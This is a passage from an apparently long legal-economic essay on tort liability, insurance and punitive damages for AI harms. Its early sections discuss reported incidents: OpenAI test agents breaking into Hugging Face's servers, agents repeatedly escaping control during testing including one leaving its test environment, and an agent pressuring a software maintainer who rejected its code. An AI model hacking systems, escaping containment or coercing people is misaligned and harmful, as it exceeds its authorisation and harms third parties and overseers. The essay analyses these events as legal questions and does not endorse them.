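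Suppose Hugging Face spent $2 million on the investigation and repairs, then sued OpenAI for negligence. OpenAI would argue that the loss was purely financial. In 2019 California's Supreme Court refused negligence claims by businesses near Los Angeles that had lost customers when a gas leak drove thousands of residents from their homes. The leak had not damaged the businesses' property. Hugging Face could answer that the agents interfered with its own servers, but a court might not accept that compromising a computer counts as damaging it.

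Trespass to chattels, the tort of interfering with someone's movable property, is a more promising route. The leading Californian case is *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Ken Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six rounds of emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 of its employees. Intel asked for an injunction, citing the time its staff had spent reading the messages and trying to block them. The California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 against Intel because the emails had not damaged or impaired its computers. The majority also thought it circular to count the cost of keeping the messages out as the injury, in the way some courts count the cost of medical monitoring.

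Hugging Face has a better claim than Intel had against Hamidi. Hamidi's emails left Intel's computers working as before, while the agents took control of machines that Hugging Face then had to rebuild. The cost of rebuilding them is easier to claim, because it repaired damage, than the cost of the new guardrails and faster alerts that Hugging Face added afterwards, which protect against future intruders.

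California's computer crime statute lets the owner of a computer sue someone who knowingly accesses it without permission, and the damages include the reasonable cost of investigating whether anything was altered or deleted. Hugging Face would find it difficult to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, because nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack it. Since January 2026 another Californian law has stopped developers from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but that does not establish what OpenAI's staff knew. A monitoring tool had alerted them to suspicious activity on 27 June, and they decided that the test did not need to stop. That decision is good evidence of carelessness, but weaker evidence that they knew agents would enter another company's computers.

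Hugging Face has not sued. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI for a full record of what the agents did and $100 million in computing power for cybersecurity work, according to Jacobs in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*.

### Lawsuits by people the agents did not attack

On 29 September 2026 the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). LASST says it was harmed because its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to brief regulators and the public (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). It is seeking orders against further unauthorised access under California's Unfair Competition Law, which does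 not give private claimants damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

The hours are a weak basis for damages but may be enough to give LASST standing to sue. In 2023 California's Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer under the same statute because its staff had spent time responding to the insurer's policy. Time spent on the lawsuit itself does not count. OpenAI can reply that briefing people about the dangers of AI is part of LASST's normal work. LASST would probably have had more difficulty in federal court, because in 2024 the US Supreme Court held that an organisation does not gain standing by spending money on information and advocacy against something it opposes.

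California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, can sue without having been injured himself. On 16 November 2026 he sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. He wants a court to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Adar and Perry proposed a similar remedy for individuals who have been endangered, rather than for the state.

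IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that Bonta also wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. According to his complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though not all of these were successful attacks. Eighty violations by each of the two named defendants would cost them only $400,000 in total. The total could be much larger if the judge counted misleading statements to consumers separately.

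The nuisance claim has some support in earlier Californian law. In 2017 an appeal court upheld an order making three paint companies pay to deal with lead paint in older houses, without proof that a child in each house had been poisoned. But that paint was still on the walls, whereas OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards since July. Bonta's best answer is his allegation that on 20 September, after the new security measures, another agent escaped its test environment during a training run, which continued for two hours before staff intervened. If he can prove this, the judge will have a continuing danger to address as well as a past mistake.

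OpenAI's spokesperson said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during tests. The fact that other labs share the problem may persuade a regulator to write a rule for the whole industry, but it is a weak defence in tort, because a court can find an entire industry careless. No court has yet ruled on California's claims.

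Most people who were only endangered have no claim. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords. A user who did so lost some time, but a court would probably treat that as a small financial loss at most. The medical monitoring cases would not help her, because they depend on a danger to health. A hospital that relies on a model from Hugging Face has even less to claim if the agents never touched the model. It also could not easily bring a public nuisance claim like the state's, because a private claimant must usually have suffered harm different in kind from everyone else's.

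### A failed attempt to change some software

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported that an AI agent had unsuccessfully pressured a software maintainer who refused its code. A maintainer decides which changes go into a piece of software that many people may use.

People who use software in that position have no claim if the code never went in, even if it would have harmed them.

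What the maintainer can claim depends on what the agent did to him. If it published false statements that damaged his reputation, he might sue for defamation, and courts presume harm for some kinds of defamatory statement. If it only sent persistent messages, an American court would probably require proof of severe distress and of outrageous conduct by whoever ran the agent. English law is more generous, because the Protection from Harassment Act 1997 allows damages for anxiety caused by repeated harassment if the defendant knew or ought to have known that the conduct amounted to harassment. The maintainer would still have to show that whoever ran the agent was responsible for its messages. If he was merely annoyed, he would almost certainly recover nothing.

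### A model held back before release

OpenAI paused the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September 2026 because of security concerns, according to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. People the model might have harmed have no claim for damages. A business that had planned a product around the model has no tort claim either, though it might have a contract claim if OpenAI had promised to supply the model.

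Deterrence is supposed to produce pauses like this one, although the pause does not by itself show that fear of lawsuits caused it. If OpenAI later released the model without fixing the problem and someone was hurt, the concerns that led to the pause would be strong evidence that the company could have foreseen the danger.

An unreleased model can still be dangerous. According to OpenAI's technical report, the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research prototype, which OpenAI says it never intended to release. Bot Mutiny reports that Florida's Attorney General has asked a court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. Such an order could cover dangers inside the laboratory, but Florida would have to justify acting before the models caused further harm.

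| Claimant | Loss | Route | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia and the families in four similar cases | Death or mental illness | Negligence and product liability | Agreed to settle in January 2026, terms undisclosed |
| Raine, Habib and Wan families | Death | Negligence and product liability | Harm is clear, so causation will probably decide the cases |
| Hill and Works | Alleged psychosis | Negligence and product liability | Depends on the diagnosis and its cause |
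| Gates | Perhaps only distress | Tort claim against OpenAI | Weak unless he proves an injury |
| Hugging Face | Investigation and repairs | Computer crime statute or trespass to chattels | Arguable, but it has not sued |
| LASST | Diverted staff time | Unfair Competition Law | Possibly an injunction, but no damages |
| California | No injury of its own needed | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance | Penalties and orders are possible |
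| Hugging Face users whose data the agents did not touch | Worry or inconvenience | Negligence | No realistic claim |
| A maintainer under pressure from an agent | Distress or damage to reputation | Defamation or harassment | Usually nothing without false statements or persistent harassment |
| People GPT-6.1 Astra might have harmed | None | None | No damages |

### Damage under the new European directive

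The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. Liability is strict, but a claimant must still prove that she suffered damage of one of three kinds:

- death or personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health"
- damage to property, apart from the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes
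- destruction or corruption of data that she does not use for professional purposes

Suppose a defective AI assistant deletes a woman's family photographs, and a specialist charges €300 to recover them. Under the new directive, she can claim the €300. The old directive did not mention data and excluded the first €500 of property damage. If she can restore the photographs from a backup at no cost, she has no loss to claim. If the assistant leaks the photographs without deleting them, the new directive does not help her, though data protection law might.

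Someone in the EU who developed psychosis from a defective chatbot could therefore have a claim, if doctors recognised the illness. Hugging Face could not claim its investigation costs under the directive, because only natural persons can claim and the directive does not cover purely financial loss. The directive would probably not cover a model that an American company uses only for research in its own laboratory.

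The directive also makes defects and causation easier to prove. A court must presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. This could help a family that cannot find out how a chatbot works, but not someone who was only endangered. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to help people prove that an AI company was at fault, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

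### The American Law Institute's AI project

The United States has no equivalent federal statute. In 2024 the American Law Institute began drafting *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. Its reporter, or lead drafter, is Mark Geistfeld, who has argued in favor of medical monitoring claims. Unlike the Institute's Restatements, its Principles are mainly for legislatures and agencies, but they can also guide judges in areas with little settled law, such as AI liability. Settlements like Garcia's leave judges with fewer decisions to follow.

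The project could consider a rule, drawn from Geistfeld's argument for monitoring, that a developer that carelessly creates a danger must pay for the reasonable steps others take to avoid being hurt. A hospital that paid to check its models after the July break-in might then recover the cost, even if it found nothing wrong. The Institute would first have to decide whether to extend his argument from medical tests to computer security.

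## When the harm would exceed what the developer can pay

Even if a hospital had a right to recover the cost of checking its models, it would still need the developer to be able to pay, as would every other claimant. A company that cannot pay the damages a court would award is judgment-proof. An accident much worse than the Hugging Face break-in could make even a large AI developer judgment-proof.

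If an accident caused more harm than the company could pay for, the victims would not be fully compensated. The company would probably also have taken too little care beforehand, like the plant owner who would not spend $2,000 to remove a small chance of a $50 billion disaster. In his 1986 article *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Steven Shavell pointed out that such a company also has little reason to buy liability insurance, because most of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on other people.

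### A $200 billion harm and a $5 billion company

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a model that could cause $200 billion in damage. Without any safety regime, the chance of this catastrophe is 2 per cent. He describes three regimes that would reduce that chance but does not add up their costs. The last two columns below are calculated from his figures and assume that the developer is strictly liable.

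| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Cost plus expected harm to everyone | Cost plus the developer's own expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive regime is easily the best if the whole harm is counted. But the developer can't lose more than $5 billion, so the basic regime is cheapest for it. Choosing the basic regime saves the developer $145 million and leaves other people with an extra $1.8 billion of expected harm.

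The developer would choose the comprehensive regime, the safest of the three, even if it owned much less than $200 billion. With $40 billion, its expected cost would be $410 million under the basic regime, $250 million under the advanced one and $240 million under the comprehensive one. The victims of a catastrophe would still recover only a fifth of their losses. In this example, then, a very rich developer might take enough care, but a smaller one would not, and neither would a rich one that could put its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets.

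### What polluters and oil drillers did

A parent company usually doesn't have to pay its subsidiary's debts. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) studies what happened when the US Supreme Court strengthened this protection in toxic waste cases. Under the Superfund law, the bill for cleaning up a polluted site can bankrupt the company responsible. The EPA claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, for example, but the company filed for bankruptcy and the agency recovered only a fraction of that.

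Some federal appeals courts used to make a parent company pay an insolvent subsidiary's clean-up bill if the parent could have controlled the subsidiary. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a parent is liable as an operator only if it ran the polluting plant itself. The ruling changed the law in some parts of the country and made little difference in others, so Akey and Appel could compare plants in the two areas before and after it. Their sample covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 subsidiary plants each.

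In the five years after *Bestfoods*, plants whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic ground pollution by 5 to 9 per cent relative to the others. They also cut pollution-reducing changes to equipment and processes by 15 to 17 per cent. Output and employment hardly changed, so the extra pollution seems to have come from less care rather than more production. The effects were concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries, as Shavell's theory predicts.

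Texas made the opposite change in 2001, when it required oil and gas drillers to buy cover for damage they could not pay for themselves. A driller usually does this with a bond, under which an insurer promises to pay if the driller does not. Drillers had been able to pay the state 3 per cent of the bond's value instead, according to a Texas Legislature committee report. The new law raised this fee to 12.5 per cent, or from $1,500 to $6,250 for a $50,000 bond, and abolished the option from September 2004.

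Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to measure the effect of the bond rule, which came into force in March 2002 and applied to drillers as their licences came up for renewal. Because drillers could not manipulate their renewal months, as the *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* explains, he could separate the rule's effect from other changes in the industry.

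According to the American Economic Association's summary, *Risky business* (2019), small drillers broke water protection rules noticeably less often in the two years after the law passed than in the two years before. The number of violations by large drillers barely changed, because they already had enough to lose. Many small drillers reduced production, and those with the worst environmental records left the industry, so larger companies with better records took over much of the drilling.

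A bonding rule also has drawbacks. Insurers charge for assessing a driller as well as for the risk, and the charge for assessment can drive out a small company whose wells are worth more than the harm they do. A rich company may also get around the rule, and save money, by selling an old well to a buyer that will go bankrupt before it has to pay for plugging. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) found that wells earning little revenue are especially likely to pass to companies with lower revenues, and that they are less likely to be plugged once sold. NBER's summary of the paper, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, puts the typical cost of plugging a well at $20,000 to $180,000. By April 2026 Texas had more than 12,000 wells with no known or solvent owner, 37 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Oil & Gas Watch's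 *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow*.

These studies are good evidence that companies become less careful when someone else will bear the loss, but weaker evidence of how much less careful an AI developer would be. Polluters and drillers deal with familiar hazards, while an executive who has never seen an AI catastrophe may underestimate the risk however much the law would make the company pay. The Texas experience still suggests that a duty to insure an AI model should follow the model if its developer sells it or moves it into a subsidiary.

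### Strict liability or negligence

Gabriel Weil, another American law professor, favours strict liability for frontier AI, with punitive damages in some cases, whereas Ramakrishnan favours negligence. In a July 2026 paper that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that a court deciding negligence looks for a precaution that the developer should have taken and didn't. But some AI failures come from behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent, so there is "no reasonable precaution that a court can say should have been taken." The developer would owe nothing for those failures and, like Shavell's careful haulier, would have no reason to do less of the dangerous activity.

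Ramakrishnan replies that a developer can always decide not to release the model. Courts have treated the decision to go ahead as negligent in similar situations. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In the English case *Bolton v Stone* (1951), Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket on a ground at all if they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. In the Raine case, for instance, OpenAI argued that it had tested the model thoroughly. He thinks a developer that released a model knowing it could not control the danger would risk punitive damages.

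He is probably right about that developer. His answer is less convincing for a developer that investigated properly and had good reason to think the risk was small. Releasing the model may have been reasonable, in which case the victims would bear the loss if the harm happened, whereas Weil would make the developer pay.

Ramakrishnan's own case for negligence starts from benefits that the developer doesn't receive. Suppose releasing a model that finds software flaws would enable $1 billion of cyberattacks but help other people prevent $3 billion of attacks, and the developer would earn $500 million. The release would leave society $2.5 billion better off, but a strictly liable developer would pay $1 billion to earn $500 million, so it wouldn't release the model. A court deciding whether the release was negligent could take the $3 billion into account. This is a strong argument for applying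 negligence to tools that defenders need as much as attackers do, but it has little force when the possible catastrophe would far exceed any benefit.

His second argument is about insolvency. Suppose a developer worth less than a trillion dollars can release a model in one of two ways, each with a 1 per cent chance of disaster. A disaster would cause a trillion dollars of damage if the developer chose the cautious way, and five trillion if it chose the more profitable one. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so liability gives it no reason to be cautious. Under negligence, caution improves its chance of persuading a jury that it took reasonable care, and so of avoiding bankruptcy. The company's lawyers can make that argument to its managers, which gives the lawyers more influence over the decision.

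Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would also give the $5 billion developer a significant incentive to adopt both of the better regimes, but his figures support this only for the advanced one. Moving from the basic regime to the comprehensive one costs $190 million. Even if that removed all risk of liability, the developer would save only the $50 million it expected to lose. No negligence rule can therefore make the comprehensive regime worth buying.

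If courts accept the advanced regime as reasonable care, the developer spends $50 million and owes nothing, which is better than $60 million with the basic regime. But a court applying Hand's formula correctly would not accept the advanced regime, because the comprehensive regime costs $150 million more and prevents another $800 million of expected harm. A developer that expected to lose in court with either of the cheaper regimes would choose the basic one, so in this example a lenient court gets more safety out of the developer than a demanding one.

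Insolvency weakens Weil's position too. Suppose releasing the model would earn the developer $100 million and benefit nobody else. Even with the comprehensive regime, the release would cost society $400 million, so it should not go ahead. But a strictly liable developer with $5 billion expects to pay only $60 million, so it releases the model anyway. Strict liability can discourage a dangerous activity only up to the amount the developer can pay, so for the largest harms that amount matters more than the choice between the two rules.

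### Reasons not to look for danger

Liability can also discourage a developer from testing its model for dangerous behaviour. Ramakrishnan warns that the results could help future claimants prove that the model caused their injuries and that the company knew about the danger, which could lead to punitive damages. Careful testing is also evidence of reasonable care, which gives the developer a reason to do it. But regulators can require tests from makers of drugs, cars and chemicals, and Ramakrishnan sees no comparable regulator for AI, so the public depends heavily on developers to discover the risks.

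The same problem affects how a developer releases a model. If users reach the model through the developer's servers, the developer may be able to tell from its logs who used it in a cyberattack. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can run a copy and the victims may never learn which model the attacker used. Publishing the weights is riskier, but it also makes an attack harder to trace to the developer's model. Under negligence, the developer has to weigh this advantage against the risk that a court will find the release careless. Strict liability removes that risk because carelessness no longer matters, though it also makes the developer pay whenever victims can trace the attack.

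A developer that has already caused a disaster may take even greater risks. Suppose it owns $5 billion and expects a court to order it to pay $8 billion next year. If it does nothing, the victims get the $5 billion and the shareholders get nothing. It could instead rush out a new model with a 20 per cent chance of earning $10 billion and an 80 per cent chance of losing $3 billion. On average this loses $400 million. But the shareholders keep $7 billion if it succeeds and are no worse off if it fails, so they gain $1.4 billion on average. The victims' expected payment falls from $5 billion to $3.2 billion. If the new model causes a second catastrophe, the shareholders lose nothing more.

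Ramakrishnan calls this a "gamble for resurrection". The study of polluters gives the idea some support, because the extra pollution came mainly from companies that were near financial distress or already owed money for environmental damage. But Akey and Appel note that several studies of other industries found no such gambling.

To counter these effects, Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators consider extra damages when a developer harms someone without having hired independent experts to look for that kind of danger. They could also make such a company's directors personally liable after a catastrophe. A director's fortune is tiny compared with $200 billion, but the threat of losing it may affect the director's decisions more than the prospect of the company's bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan doubts any such change would be enough, and wants regulators or independent experts to check for dangers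 before they cause harm. In 2024 he called tort law the best way to regulate AI, but he now thinks highly dangerous capabilities are emerging and that tort law can't be the main protection against them.

### A model bill for catastrophic harm

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) takes Weil's side. The Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published this model bill in July 2026 for legislators to adopt. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which means any of the following, in one event or over 12 months:

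- at least 100 deaths
- at least 500 serious injuries
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- at least $1 billion of property damage.

The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and powerful enough to cause such harm. A developer could not argue in its defence that the model had acted on its own. Developers that publish a model's weights would be strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by someone else's modified version. Victims would have six years to sue after discovering the injury. Contracts that shift liability to smaller companies would be void.

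So the bill still requires harm, and much more of it than ordinary tort law does. No one could claim compensation under the bill if a model nearly caused a thousand deaths but injured nobody. If the model killed 99 people and did no other damage, their families would have to rely on existing law, which the bill leaves in place.

The Institute argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when all the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. To address this, Ramakrishnan would change negligence law so that a jury could infer the developer's negligence, without further proof, when a model did something that would be a serious crime or an intentional tort if a human did it. The developer could still try to persuade the jury that it had been careful, but the change would remove much of the practical difference between the two sides for clear malfunctions.

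Strict liability would make the victims' case easier to win, but it would not give the developer more money to pay them. The bill helps a little by making every frontier developer involved in building the model liable for the whole harm, so victims could collect from a richer company if a poorer one failed. The Institute's summary lists no insurance requirement. If the $5 billion developer had built its model alone, the bill would not change its reason to choose the basic safety regime.

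### Insurance as a substitute for assets

A law that makes the developer insure against a larger loss can change that choice. Suppose its liability is limited to the amount it insures, it must insure that whole amount, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out. If the cover is C, the comprehensive regime costs less than the advanced one when

$200 million + 0.001C < $50 million + 0.005C,

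or when C is above $37.5 billion. The table shows the total cost of each regime, including the premium.

| Compulsory cover | Basic | Advanced | Comprehensive | Cheapest regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $60 million | $75 million | $205 million | Basic |
| $20 billion | $210 million | $150 million | $220 million | Advanced |
| $40 billion | $410 million | $250 million | $240 million | Comprehensive |

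Cover far below $200 billion is therefore enough to change the developer's behaviour, though it leaves most of the harm uncompensated if the catastrophe happens.

The result depends on the insurer knowing which regime the developer has adopted and charging accordingly. If the insurer can't tell and charges every developer $200 million for $40 billion of cover, the developer's cheapest choice is to spend nothing on safety. Without insurance, it would at least have paid for the basic regime. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss.

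### How the nuclear industry pays

The United States has had a compulsory scheme for nuclear power since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. It has two layers of money:

1. The operator of each large power plant site must buy private liability insurance, which has covered $500 million since January 2024.
2. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country contributes to the excess, up to about $158 million for each of its reactors. With roughly 95 reactors, this comes to about $15 billion.

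Together the layers provide about $15.5 billion, which is roughly the limit on the industry's liability. If an accident cost more, Congress would have to decide how to compensate the remaining victims. The government adjusts the second layer for inflation every five years, most recently in 2023.

The scheme can also pay out when nobody has been injured. If a state or local official reasonably orders an evacuation because of an imminent radiation danger, the scheme covers liability for the evacuation even if no radiation escapes. Mark Geistfeld argues for medical monitoring on similar grounds, treating a reasonable step to avoid injury as part of the cost of the danger. An equivalent rule for AI might compensate a hospital that officials ordered to shut down its computers because an escaped AI agent was threatening them.

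Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, would copy much of the nuclear scheme. He proposes strict liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or "easily could have caused" them. Only the developer would be liable, up to a cap, and it would have to carry insurance. The definition of an Occurrence includes near misses, but the developer would still be liable only for harm that resulted. Someone slightly injured in a near miss would benefit from strict liability, but people who were only endangered would get nothing unless the law also covered what they spent on precautions.

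Trout argues that a liability cap set well above developers' assets and backed by insurance makes them pay more than they would now, because bankruptcy already limits what they pay. This is right as long as the cap exceeds the developer's assets. For a company with $100 billion in assets, a $15 billion cap would reduce what it could have to pay.

He also expects insurance to help with overconfidence, because developers must pay premiums now and someone outside the company sets them. The developers that move fastest may be those that most underestimate the danger, and they will not worry much about damages they might owe in ten years.

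A fund the size of the nuclear one would be too small for the example above. With $15.5 billion of cover priced to the risk, the developer would choose the advanced regime. The second layer would also be hard to copy because there are few frontier developers. Five of them would have to promise $7.5 billion each to raise $37.5 billion, and Ramakrishnan's developer has only $5 billion in assets.

### When insurers reduce risk

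Insurers can make accidents less likely if their efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that coverage encourages. They can charge riskier customers more, require customers to pay the first part of any loss, inspect them, and refuse to insure those that ignore safety standards. Some insurers have also funded safety research and lobbied for stricter regulation. Others have charged too little to win customers, or encouraged them to treat compliance as a formality and hide information that might be used in court.

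In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) tries to explain the difference. Insurers can do the most good where companies have little incentive to prevent harm because they couldn't pay for it, are racing competitors, or underestimate rare disasters. Whether insurers do so depends on the policyholders, the type of risk, the insurers themselves, and how the insurance market works. Trout thinks the best prospects are catastrophes that harm outsiders, since customers already punish a company whose product harms them.

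The nuclear industry is his main example of success. A single pool, American Nuclear Insurers, provides the liability cover and sends specialist engineers to inspect plants. It has no rival that could win business by scrutinizing plants less. Operators also have their own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and each has good reason to support it, since an accident at one plant would damage every operator's reputation. The Institute once told a company's board and the nuclear regulator that the company's managers had ignored warnings, and the chief executive lost his job.

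Trout therefore recommends a narrow rule requiring a few major AI developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through one specialist insurer they own together. A developer could not use an insurer it alone owned, since that would only move its own money between accounts. He warns against a broad requirement to insure against everyday AI losses because it would give insurers little reason to study catastrophes. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain if developers have to buy insurance, though he states that it did not fund the research.

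The comparison with nuclear power is helpful but incomplete. A reactor stays the same for years, and the engineers who inspect it understand the main ways it can fail. An AI developer may change its model every few months, and inspectors would be looking for behaviour that even the developer can't yet predict. A single insurer could afford more research into those failures than several competing insurers could, but the research might still fail.

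### What a developer can buy in 2026

No insurer sells anything close to $37.5 billion of cover for AI. According to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, Munich Re offers a policy against errors by AI models with a limit of up to $50 million, so a developer would need 750 such policies to reach $37.5 billion. The head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, said the largest developers are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He has an interest in saying this demand is unmet, but the low limits on existing policies suggest that he is right.

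Even a small policy can have some effect on safety, because insurers often run simulated tests of a model before they agree to cover it. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, has suggested that an insurer might in some circumstances refuse to cover executives' personal liability for a safety problem that staff had reported to them. That would make warnings harder to ignore, but it might also discourage staff from writing them down.

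Ordinary business policies often cover AI losses because they don't mention AI. The law firm Jones Day's *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026) advises that many existing policies should still cover them, but that customers need to check the wording at every renewal. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury and property damage as well as for harms such as defamation.

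Berkley, an American insurer, has gone further with an exclusion for any claim arising from the "use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone, according to the National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. A general policy with that clause would give an AI developer almost no cover for the claims it most needs to insure. AIG has also proposed exclusions, but it told a state regulator that it had no plans to use them immediately, according to *The coverage gap* in the newsletter aicentral. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has said it will advise customers to look elsewhere if an insurer excludes AI.

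Leading cyber insurers, by contrast, now expressly cover AI. But Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that a policy with a $5 million limit may pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. Some policies also exclude a single AI failure that affects many customers at once.

That exclusion points to the main reason cover is scarce, which is that many claims could arrive at once. An executive at the broker Aon said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of claims arising from the same model. An insurer can normally rely on only a few of its customers having large losses in the same year. But if thousands of businesses use the same model, one fault could harm all of them on the same day.

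If legislators required $40 billion of cover tomorrow, they would in effect ban frontier development, since nobody could comply. They could start with a smaller amount and raise it as the insurance market grew, or the government could insure the upper part, as Trout suggests for risks that private insurers cannot take on. If the government charged nothing, the developer would have no more reason to be careful than it has now. If it charged according to risk, it would need a good estimate of the chance of an event that has never happened. With $40 billion of cover, an official who put the risk under the comprehensive regime at 0.15 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent would add $20 million to the premium, and the advanced regime would again be cheaper for the developer.

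A regulator deciding whether to *require* the comprehensive regime could use a much rougher estimate. The comprehensive regime costs $150 million more than the advanced regime and reduces the chance of a $200 billion catastrophe by a further 0.4 percentage points. It would be worth requiring even if the true reduction were only 0.08 points.

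## Punitive damages for catastrophes that could never be compensated

Insurance can only make a developer face losses that an insurer could cover and that someone would be left to claim. Gabriel Weil proposes punitive damages for anything larger. If an AI system causes an injury that the developer can pay for, in a way that suggests a catastrophe could have resulted, the court would add a sum for that possible catastrophe. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024), which he has since retitled *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, sets out the idea. It was still part of his framework in February 2026, according to *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), Harvard Law School's notice of a talk he gave there.

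Weil's (2024) main illustration in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and they fall ill and sue. The developer presumably thought the system was safe, but could not have been confident that any failure would be this limited. Weil supposes that 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, and that a jury finds the system also had a 0.2 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $2 billion, so each participant would get $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

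This scheme still requires harm. The participants can sue because they are ill, and if the trial had hurt nobody, the developer would owe nothing for the risk. Adar and Perry would go further and let people who were endangered but unhurt claim punitive damages. Weil wants punitive damages mainly for their effect on developers, and suggests that part of the money go to an AI safety fund instead of to the participants.

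### An invented example

Suppose a developer with $5 billion in assets is about to release a model. The release has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $10 million accident and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

The expected harm is $100,000 from the accident and $100 million from the catastrophe. If the developer owed only compensatory damages, it would expect to lose $100,000 from the accident and $50,000 from the catastrophe, which is a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing its $5 billion. It would therefore not spend $30 million to remove the risk of a catastrophe, even though doing so would prevent $100 million in expected harm to others.

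A court can charge the developer for the catastrophe only if the accident happens, which it does in one case out of 100. If A is the punitive award, the developer bears the whole risk when

0.01 × A = $100 million,

so A must be $10 billion, a thousand times the compensation.

In his clinical trial example, Weil instead sets the award equal to the expected harm of $2 billion, without dividing it by the chance that the participants would fall ill. If that chance were one in ten, a developer deciding whether to run the trial would expect to pay only $200 million for $2 billion of expected harm.

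His formula, in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, leaves room for both approaches. The punitive award to a claimant is

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA).

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, CP is the claimant's compensatory damages, and CT is the total compensable harm that the developer's conduct was expected to cause. The last fraction measures how closely the claimant's injury is connected to the catastrophe, and it equals 1 if the system can cause only one kind of accident. In the invented example, N is $100 million, CP is $10 million and CT is $100,000, so the award is $10 billion. But Weil also writes that estimating CT means working out how much compensable harm the system has *actually* done. CT would then be $10 million, and the award would drop to $100 million. Only the larger award achieves his stated aim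 that developers should expect to pay for roughly the harm they expect to cause.

### The ordinary multiplier

Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if and only if the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. They would then set total damages equal to the harm divided by the probability that the injurer has to pay for it.

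When only a third of the chemical plant's sick neighbours could trace their disease to the leak, the company chose a cheap seal over a proper valve. Under this rule, each neighbour who won would get three times $500,000, or $1.5 million, of which $1 million would be punitive. The company would again expect to pay about $10 million after a leak, so it would buy the valve.

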